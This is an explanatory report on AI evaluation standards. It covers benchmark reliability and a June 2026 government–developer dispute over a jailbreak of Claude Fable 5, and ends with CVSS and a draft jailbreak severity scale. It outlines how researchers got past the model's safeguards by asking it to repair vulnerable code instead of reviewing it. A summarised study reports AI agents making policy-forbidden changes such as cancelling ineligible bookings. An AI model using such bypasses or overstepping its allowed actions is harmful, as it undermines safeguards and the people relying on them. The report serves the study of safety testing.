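# Technical standards for AI safety and security as a common reference for regulators and developers

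## What a technical standard is and where disputes over AI test results begin

A technical standard is a published document that sets definitions, test methods, requirements or management processes for common use. Standards cover the size of printer paper, the strength of bicycle helmets and the way hospitals sterilise instruments. Governments, standards bodies and companies are now writing them for artificial intelligence, including frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Part of the aim is to give regulators and developers the same terms and tests, so that they argue less over what a safety or security test shows. In June 2026, for example, a government and a developer clashed over a jailbreak of the model Claude Fable 5. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

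The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard more narrowly, as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" (Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, 2013). Much of what people in AI call a standard would not meet this definition, because one company or a small group wrote it and no recognised body approved it. People outside AI also use the word loosely. ASTM International (2024), an American standards organisation, observed that even people who develop standards use it as a catch-all in conversation.

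### Kinds of standard and who writes them

Five kinds matter most for AI.

- A vocabulary standard fixes what words mean. A driver and a garage cannot agree that a tyre is worn until "tread depth" means the same thing to both.
- A test method is a set procedure that produces a result. ASTM International's *What Kind of Standard Is It, Anyway?* gives the example of measuring how well a tyre's rubber resists cutting.
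- A performance requirement sets the result that a product must reach, and usually names the test method that decides the matter. One example in BSI's *What are the seven different types of British Standards*, a guide from Britain's national standards body, is the surgical gown, which has to keep infectious agents from passing between staff and patients.
- A management process standard describes how an organisation should run part of its work. The AI Standards Hub mentions factory practices that keep supermarket food safe. An inspector who applies such a standard looks at the factory's routines and may never test a sandwich.
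- A graded scale sorts things into levels. BSI cites a classification of the conditions in which people ride bicycles, which gives shops and customers the same terms.

A company can hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, even if nobody has tested any of its models against a performance requirement. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that standards committees had begun with vocabulary and were moving on to management processes, but had done much less on measurement and testing. Measurement and testing still lagged two years later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to benchmark testing, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

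ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI in which each participating country has one vote. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) counts 45 participating countries and 25 observers. CEN and CENELEC do the equivalent work for Europe, and bodies such as BSI do it for single countries. Industry consortia such as MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum publish benchmarks and guidance, as do government agencies such as NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). These newer groups work faster and more closely with AI companies. Their documents often function as standards without having gone through the formal consensus procedure.

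### How a voluntary document gains legal force

Nearly all these documents are voluntary when they are first published. A standard that makes products fit together tends to spread on its own, since a railway with an odd gauge cannot run its neighbour's trains. But a company that adopts a safety standard bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Roberts and Ziosi argue that safety standards therefore need pressure from law, customers or reputation.

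A law can most directly push companies to follow a standard by citing it, which makes compliance mandatory. A regulator can also accept compliance as evidence. Under EU law, meeting certain standards creates a presumption of conformity, meaning the company is treated as meeting the legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. A customer can also write the standard into a contract, and a court can consult it to decide what a careful company would have done.

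A technical document can supply details that a law leaves out, as happened in American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities, but it does not define a disparity or a fair test. According to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (2026), federal guidelines from 1978 specified how to measure pass rates by group, what gap counts as a problem, and what kind of study shows that a test predicts job performance. Where nobody has published such a document, according to the article, a company's own paperwork takes its place, and courts and regulators may judge the company by it.

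### From a model to a conclusion

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Safeguards are the training, filters, access limits and monitoring that keep people from misusing a model.

1. The tester picks an exact version of the model and decides whether to leave its safeguards on.
2. The tester writes or selects tasks, for instance a few hundred harmful requests.
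3. The tester decides how hard to push: which tools, which prompts, how many attempts. This effort to bring out a model's full ability goes by the name of elicitation.
4. The model responds, and a person, a fixed rule or a second AI model (a "judge") scores each response.
5. The tester compares the total with a baseline, such as an older model or people with a search engine.
6. Someone decides whether the result is high enough to call for action.

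Two parties can look at the same test result and disagree about what was tested, how it was measured, which baseline applies, or which threshold should trigger action.

Disagreement over what was tested is the easiest to overlook. A developer may test the product that customers use, while a government tester examines the same model with its filters off. The two reports then cover different systems under the same model name.

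*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) took five popular collections of harmful requests, each with its own scoring procedure, and applied every procedure to every collection. The researchers generated each answer once, using 13 open models, and reused it, so differences between scorers on the same requests could come only from the scoring. For one collection, about 97% of the answers counted as unsafe under its own scorer and about 12% under the scorer that demanded specific harmful detail. The 97% figure is largely due to a scorer that treated almost any reply as unsafe, which the researchers dropped from later comparisons. Without it, the range is still about 12% to 45%. One model, tuned for finance, moved across nine places in the safety ranking depending on the combination of requests and scorer.

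All five collections drew their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers, so they started with nearly the same vocabulary, but their results still disagree. A shared list of harms is therefore not enough to produce consistent measurements. The models in the study were mostly small, so the exact figures may not carry over to frontier systems.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion even when everyone accepts the test score. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) endorses the view of Australia's Productivity Commission that a technology should be compared with what would happen without it. On this view, a self-driving car should be compared with a licensed human driver rather than with roads free of deaths, which have never existed. For AI misuse, the corresponding quantity is uplift, meaning what a model adds to what a person could already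 do with other available tools.

A threshold is the result at which a developer or regulator has committed to act, and choosing one involves judging how much risk to accept. The 1978 US hiring guidelines contain a "four-fifths rule", which treats a group's selection rate as a possible sign of discrimination if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. The arithmetic is the same in the UK, but one expert told Roberts and Ziosi that deploying a standard built on that rule would be illegal there.

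AI companies currently make many of these choices themselves. The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026, but *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Lena, 2026) argues that the office's enforcement relies on definitions that providers partly set and that are hard to compare. Providers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions.

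A developer and a regulator may follow the same test standard and still disagree about the result. Suppose they want to know whether a chatbot helps beginners pick a common door lock. The standard requires forty volunteers per group, allows each thirty minutes, and counts a success only if the lock opens undamaged. Both sides accept that 12 of 40 volunteers succeed with the chatbot. The developer compares this with a group that had a search engine, in which 10 succeeded, and reports a gain of five percentage points. The regulator compares it with a group that had no help, in which 2 succeeded, and reports a gain of 25 points.

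The developer has promised to act at 20 points and the regulator would act at five, so even if they agreed on the search engine as the baseline, they would still disagree about whether to act. The regulator then repeats the test on a version without filters, which some business customers can obtain, and 22 of 40 succeed. The test method specifies how to measure, but not which baseline, threshold or version to use. It also sets a group size too small to distinguish 12 successes from 10 with any confidence.

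### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently different testers, or the same tester twice, get the same result. Validity is how well a result measures the risk that people take it to measure. A hundred laboratories could run the lock test and report the same figure every time, but the figure would be a poor guide to burglary if burglars mostly kick doors in.

Older fields have a standard way to handle part of this problem. ASTM International asks that a test method end with a statement of its precision, meaning the spread of repeated results, and its bias, meaning systematic error. Stating the bias requires an accepted reference value, such as the known pressure of a tyre. There is often no such value for the harmfulness of a chatbot's answer, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out, so the scorer has to infer harm from signs such as compliance or actionable detail.

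*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows that an AI judge can give consistent verdicts that often differ from a benchmark's own scoring. Im ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which an AI agent could change airline bookings and shop orders, and had a judge model pass or fail each one. When the judge assessed the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. Its verdicts matched the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct outcome, only 56.2% of the time.

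That second figure alone does not show which scorer was wrong, so two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a change that policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that was not eligible for cancellation. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of these, depending on what material it received. A simple rule that checked for changes where none was due caught all 11, though it had the advantage of the benchmark's answer key.

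Human experts, by contrast, can disagree about the same AI responses. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated the safety of AI responses on mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. Their disagreements followed differences in clinical framework. A stricter rubric could probably make them agree, but it might do so by adopting one framework's answer without establishing which answer protects patients. Similarly, a standard that requires every tester to use the same method can lead them all to repeat any mistake in that method.

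Validity needs other evidence. The scoring criteria in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) include a precise definition of the trait being tested, results that match other measures of that trait, and checks for more mundane explanations such as memorisation.

### Hopes and doubts

Supporters of standards hope that common terms and comparable evidence will at least leave less to argue about. Yoo doubts that anyone could carry out the impact assessments that the EU's AI Act calls for without some standard to measure against. Just Security sensibly suggests testing any rule by whether a regulator can judge a company's compliance against something other than the company's own choices.

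Governments have begun work on testing. In July 2026, a network of public institutes from ten jurisdictions completed its first guide to evaluation practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) linked trust in AI to a shared understanding of why systems behave as they do. The guide, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover how to interpret results, so testers who follow it could still disagree about baselines and thresholds.

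Formal standards may be too slow for AI testing. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop, and committees typically revise standards every five years, while an AI test can become outdated within months. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should standardise settled matters and leave the newest test methods to quicker organisations. They draw on 50 interviews centred on fairness in language models, so their wider conclusion rests more on argument than on evidence, but some governments are taking a similar approach. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes to develop good practice with companies first, which could later become material for formal standards, and says the aim is not to mandate requirements.

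*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) recommends minimum reliability scores for evaluations but warns that those minimums may themselves become compliance checkboxes. A tester could meet the minimum with a test that measures the wrong thing.

Who writes the standards is also disputed. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that some large technology companies place experts on several national committees, which multiplies their influence because each country has one vote, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours a week for the work. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, object that relying heavily on industry for technical standards leaves value judgements to private actors; Clark co-founded the AI developer Anthropic. Cost also favours incumbents, since large firms can absorb the expense of overlapping standards, while small vendors, as CEPA notes, may struggle to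 pay the consultants and auditors. Yoo accepts the danger of industry capture but replies that government rules are open to it too, so the choice is between two imperfect systems.

To reduce the risk of standardizing the wrong test too soon, Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that standards bodies set minimum evidence for any claim based on an evaluation, without requiring everyone to use the same benchmark. That evidence could include a calibrated judge, a versioned protocol and a conclusion no broader than the data.

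## The June 2026 dispute over a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced the developer Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past the safeguards of one of them, Claude Fable 5. Officials and the company then disagreed for almost three weeks about how much that finding mattered.

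### From release to recall and back

In April, Anthropic launched an earlier model, Mythos, but gave access only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The access programme, Project Glasswing, let those organisations repair their own systems before attackers found the same flaws. On 9 June, Anthropic released two new models of this class, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

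Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week and found a way of prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have withheld. In one case, it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called officials.

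Accounts differ on what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and applied inside the United States too, because export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner there as a "deemed export". The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

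Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June, Herrera and Nolan report. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, allowing more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), mentions Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards" without giving details. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

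The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, presumably because the government could approve its users one organisation at a time.

### The government's case

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, gave the fullest public account in a post on 13 June. By his account, a partner both sides trusted had reported a way to bypass the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the bypass.

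Sacks also rejected the idea that the jailbreak was minor. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays his argument that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. However, his account of the refusal is second-hand, since his post opens by saying that it sets out what he believes after conversations with people inside and outside government.

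Unnamed officials gave similar accounts. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and described a loss of trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* recounts that another told Politico the controls were "a last resort" after officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would not have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had warned the company beforehand that this release would be the first test of Trump's 2 June executive order on AI security.

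Officials were less consistent about how much access the bypass gave. Axios' sources described access to "portions" of Mythos, while Fox Business reported that the bypass opened Mythos's full cyber abilities. Neither report includes technical evidence for its claim.

Some of the government's worries had little to do with the jailbreak. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reports that Lutnick wrote in the directive that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. The source did not identify the group or explain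 why the White House suspected this. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised Chinese access in the conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

The Washington Post, whose reporting Herrera and Nolan summarise, traced the mistrust further back. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

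Herrera and Nolan also mention press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. This is the broadest demand attributed to the government and the most weakly sourced. Sacks asked only for a fix to the reported jailbreak, and the government eventually accepted much less than perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's case

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that if every frontier developer had to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people on those grounds, all new releases would stop. The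 company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. A source close to Anthropic separately told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

By 30 June Anthropic had test results to support its claim about other models. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the single demonstration exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

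Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Before launch, its staff, the US government, UK AISI and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic still expected people to find jailbreaks. It aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or make them very expensive to produce, and to detect and shut down successful attacks through monitoring, which is why it required customers to accept 30 days of data retention. Herrera and Nolan note that many security experts agree every current model can be jailbroken in some way, so a demand for guardrails that nobody can bypass would amount to a ban.

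Anthropic's description of the finding as minor depends on how it sets its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. A request to build a chain of exploits is plainly dangerous, but a request to search a program for flaws is ambiguous, because both the program's owner and an attacker could use the answer. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic also has them block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra range the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

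Airport staff do much the same when they make a metal detector sensitive enough to pick up belt buckles. If it misses a buckle, it has failed at that setting, but it might still detect every gun.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far past the safety margin they reach. A minor jailbreak gets answers from inside the margin, or sometimes from the ambiguous area beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. The company classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

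### Outside readings of the evidence

Anthropic privately sent the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

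Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass, because finding, fixing and testing are everyday work for defenders. She concluded that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. However, Kahn (2026) notes in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weak spots.

Moussouris's reading did not bring the two sides closer. Kahn cites an Axios source who said the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her may have made matters worse. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that the other signatories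 had not read the report. The letter is therefore useful evidence about what other models could do but much weaker evidence about what Amazon had found.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This account of its verdict comes from Anthropic's post of 30 June, which includes none of CAISI's methods or figures. If Anthropic reported it correctly, the department that imposed the controls also employed the people who rated the safeguards so highly.

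SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that UK AISI's red-team lead, whose group tests models by attacking them, wrote on release day of "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic maintained on 30 June that nobody had found one. Both statements can be true. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether UK AISI's work had influenced the order.

### The new classifier and its cost

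Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The figure covers only one technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would handle a new one, or even a close variation. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not publish how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive.

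Moussouris had been wrong that nobody could block the behaviour, but right that blocking it would hinder defenders. In July Moussouris was still criticising "trigger-happy guardrails" for shutting defenders out. Whether the block was worthwhile depends on how many attackers the classifier stops and how much legitimate work it interrupts, and Anthropic has published neither figure.

### What a published standard could have settled

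Amazon's finding concerned Fable 5 with its safeguards on, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards by design and relies on Anthropic choosing who can use it. A flaw in Fable 5's filters is therefore poor evidence about Mythos 5. A standard format for jailbreak reports could have made this distinction clear by requiring the exact model, the safeguards in force, the model's output and the amount of work people did afterwards. It is still unclear how much work people did in this case. Anthropic writes that the model produced the demonstration exploit, while Moussouris describes researchers building test scripts from its output by hand. However, a standard format would not have obliged officials to show Anthropic the evidence they had.

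The parties had no common definition of a jailbreak. Moussouris saw normal use, Anthropic saw a minor lapse, and Sacks saw a way into a cyberweapon. In a post after Fable 5's return, Anthropic listed repairing simple flaws as harmless and exploit development as something the classifiers should block. By that list, the demonstration exploit looks like a failure beyond the safety margin. But it gave an attacker no advantage, because a much smaller model could write the same code. A published definition would have had to specify whether to judge a jailbreak by the the kind of work the model did or by what an attacker gained from it.

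A standard could also have required harder test material. The flaws in Amazon's code were either public or planted, and Anthropic described the ones it saw as simple. Strong and weak models will do equally well on easy flaws, so Anthropic's comparison shows that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but not whether the same prompts would have revealed flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but it published no test on difficult, unpublished flaws to support this.

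Anthropic and the administration used different baselines. Anthropic compared the jailbroken answers with those of other public models. An administration official judged the capability of the underlying model, telling Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A standard that measured uplift against widely available tools would have favoured Anthropic on the Amazon examples, and testers could have run the comparison in days. It would not have satisfied an official who thought any gap in the safeguards on such a capable model was too dangerous.

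Nobody had published a threshold for when a jailbreak should trigger action. Anthropic thought a narrow jailbreak should lead to a patch, while the government ordered a recall. A standard can make such decisions more predictable by stating a threshold, but someone with authority still has to choose it. By the end of June, the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW, so a second developer had reason to want a clear threshold.

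Anthropic partly blamed the dispute on the lack of a standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The company had an interest in this explanation, because it shifts attention from its own conduct to a gap in the industry's rules. The models also became available again before the scale existed, after direct talks, a new classifier and promises of closer cooperation. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but this did not prevent the order.

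Much of the dispute concerned matters that no test method could settle. If intelligence agencies believed that a Chinese group had obtained Mythos, a perfect score for Fable 5's classifiers would not have reassured them. Anthropic said nobody had raised this suspicion with it, so it could not respond. The two sides were also already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that this had played any part, but Senator Mark Warner questioned in CyberScoop whether the administration was acting on objective security concerns or on its open hostility to Anthropic.

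A procedural standard might have helped with the dispute over what each side had refused to do. Software companies already have international standards, co-written by Moussouris, for receiving and handling vulnerability reports. An equivalent for jailbreaks could require each side to name a contact, require the government to hand over the evidence, and set a deadline for the developer to respond. With a dated written request and reply, both sides could at least have checked whether Amodei had declined to fix the bypass or had never received the details.

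## Scoring severity: software vulnerabilities and AI jailbreaks

Anthropic modelled its proposed severity scale for jailbreaks on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Security teams have used CVSS for about two decades to rate vulnerabilities, or software flaws that an attacker can exploit, from 0 to 10. That is long enough for researchers to check whether people using the same scale arrive at the same scores.

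A US government advisory council developed CVSS, and FIRST, a US-based non-profit, now owns and manages it. CVSS is meant to give a flaw the same score no matter who scores it, so that a software maker, its customers and a government agency all mean the same thing by "critical".

### How CVSS produces a score

Version 4.0 came out on 1 November 2023, according to the NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The scorer starts with eleven questions about the flaw itself, called the base metrics. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists five on how hard the flaw is to exploit:

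- Attack vector: can the attacker strike over a network, from an adjacent network, only with local access, or only by touching the machine?
- Attack complexity: is the attack simple or difficult to carry out?
- Attack requirements: does the attack work only under particular conditions?
- Privileges required: does the attacker need an account, and how powerful a one?
- User interaction: does a victim have to do nothing, something passive or something active?

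The other six concern damage. The scorer rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for other systems the attack reaches through it.

Three further groups of metrics are optional. Threat metrics record how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw, and environmental metrics adapt the score to one organisation's systems. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies that if the scorer leaves the metrics in either group blank, the calculation assumes the worst case. Supplemental metrics, such as whether an attacker could automate the attack or whether people could get hurt, add information but never change the score.

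A software calculator for version 4.0, such as Debian's *CVSS::v4*, assigns the answers to one of a fixed set of classes called MacroVectors, looks up the score for that class, and lowers it if the answers are milder than the worst case in the class. Version 3.1, which many organisations still use, has a formula simple enough to work out by hand.

A 2016 flaw in Google Chrome let an attacker run code on a victim's computer by using a specially made image inside a PDF to make the browser write to memory it should not touch. In its worked examples, FIRST answers the version 3.1 questions for this flaw as follows, and each answer has a fixed numerical weight.

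1. The attack comes over the network (0.85).
2. Its complexity is low (0.77).
3. The attacker needs no account (0.85).
4. A victim has to open the file (0.62).
5. The damage stays within the part of the system that has the flaw, so "scope" is unchanged.
6. Confidentiality, integrity and availability all suffer badly (0.56 each).

Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 2.84. Impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87, where 0.44 is 1 − 0.56. The two add up to 8.71, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High, and scores of 9.0 or above count as Critical.

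FIRST rates a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat the same way on every metric except the attack vector. Acrobat opens a file that is already on the computer, so the vector is local, which has a weight of 0.55 and lowers the score to 7.8.

### How consistently people apply it

Many professionals disagree with FIRST about those two attack vectors. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who were then using CVSS. The researchers first asked experienced scorers which questions cause arguments, then chose eight common security issues, most of which raise those questions. Each participant scored four of them under version 3.1. About 30% rated the Chrome flaw's attack vector as local, and about 40% rated the Acrobat flaw's as network. One participant pointed out that the PDF comes from the network.

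Participants disagreed most about scope. For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined it, roughly 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". Agreement was below 0.1 for all five, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing only the scope of the Chrome flaw raises its score from 8.8 to 9.6, which moves it from High to Critical.

Participants' own scores also changed over time. When 59 of them rescored two of the same issues nine months later, 68% changed the severity band of at least one. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 fell in a different band.

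Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. Participants who used the official documents when scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. This suggests clearer guidance would help more than senior staff would, although the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation.

The study probably overstates everyday disagreement. Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked contentious questions, and their participants scored alone from short descriptions, whereas a workplace assessment involves about ten people on average. But the paper also summarises an earlier survey of 384 people by Holm and Afridi, which chose most of its vulnerabilities at random and still found that 38% of ratings fell in a different severity band from the NVD's. CVSS version 4.0 has since dropped the scope metric and divided user interaction into passive and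 active, which may resolve some of these disagreements, but both surveys came too early to test that.

About 80% of participants still found CVSS useful. One liked its questions but disliked its scoring. The answers are useful apart from the score, and CVSS records them beside it in a short line of text called a vector string. Two people who score a flaw at 8.8 and 7.8 can compare their strings, see that they differ only about the attack vector, and limit their argument to that.

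### Severity and risk

CVSS base scores rate the severity of a flaw without accounting for its circumstances. A missing stair, for example, is a severe defect but poses little risk in a locked and empty building. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", and FIRST takes the same position. Many users treat it as one anyway. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 56% used CVSS to assess risk and 59% to decide which flaws to fix first, while only 55% used any of the optional scores that account for circumstances.

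Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a July 2026 article by a security practitioner, cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. For years the US government set repair deadlines largely by base score. According to the article, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA has now replaced that approach with a decision tree that considers factors such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. Another tool, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

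FIRST replies that critics mistake one part of CVSS for the whole. Version 4.0 introduced separate names for scores that use only base metrics (CVSS-B) and scores that also use threat and environmental metrics (CVSS-BTE). The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) quotes FIRST's aim of reinforcing the idea that "CVSS is not just the Base score". FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as worst-case severity and strongly recommends adding the other metrics.

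This reading of the standard is correct. But each organisation has to do extra work to use the additional metrics, and it is easy to copy a published score into a contract or a deadline without its definition.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) on 2 July 2026, the day after Fable 5 returned to the market. Anthropic says the scale is meant to let developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has five levels: CJS-0 (Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

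Four scores, or axes, determine the level. The point ranges come from a Chinese technology article, 新智元's *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026).

| Axis | Points | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 to 4 | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model works at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | 0 to 2 | Works on a single vulnerability | Works across several kinds of attack |
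| Ease of weaponisation | 0 to 2 | Turning it into an attack takes a lot of skilled manual work | A single prompt is enough |
| Discoverability | 0 to 2 | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

Capability gain, also called uplift, concerns knowledge of cyberattacks, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill with language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Unreliable output lowers capability gain. If a model reports a hundred flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify the real ones.

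The scorer begins with capability gain. If it is zero, the scorer rates the finding CJS-0 and stops, however famous or easy the jailbreak is. Otherwise, the scorer adds up the scores on the four axes, and the total, out of 10, determines a provisional level.

Judgement can then raise that level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed findings.

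*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of the draft's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a well-known database attack, of the kind found in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

### One behaviour, three levels

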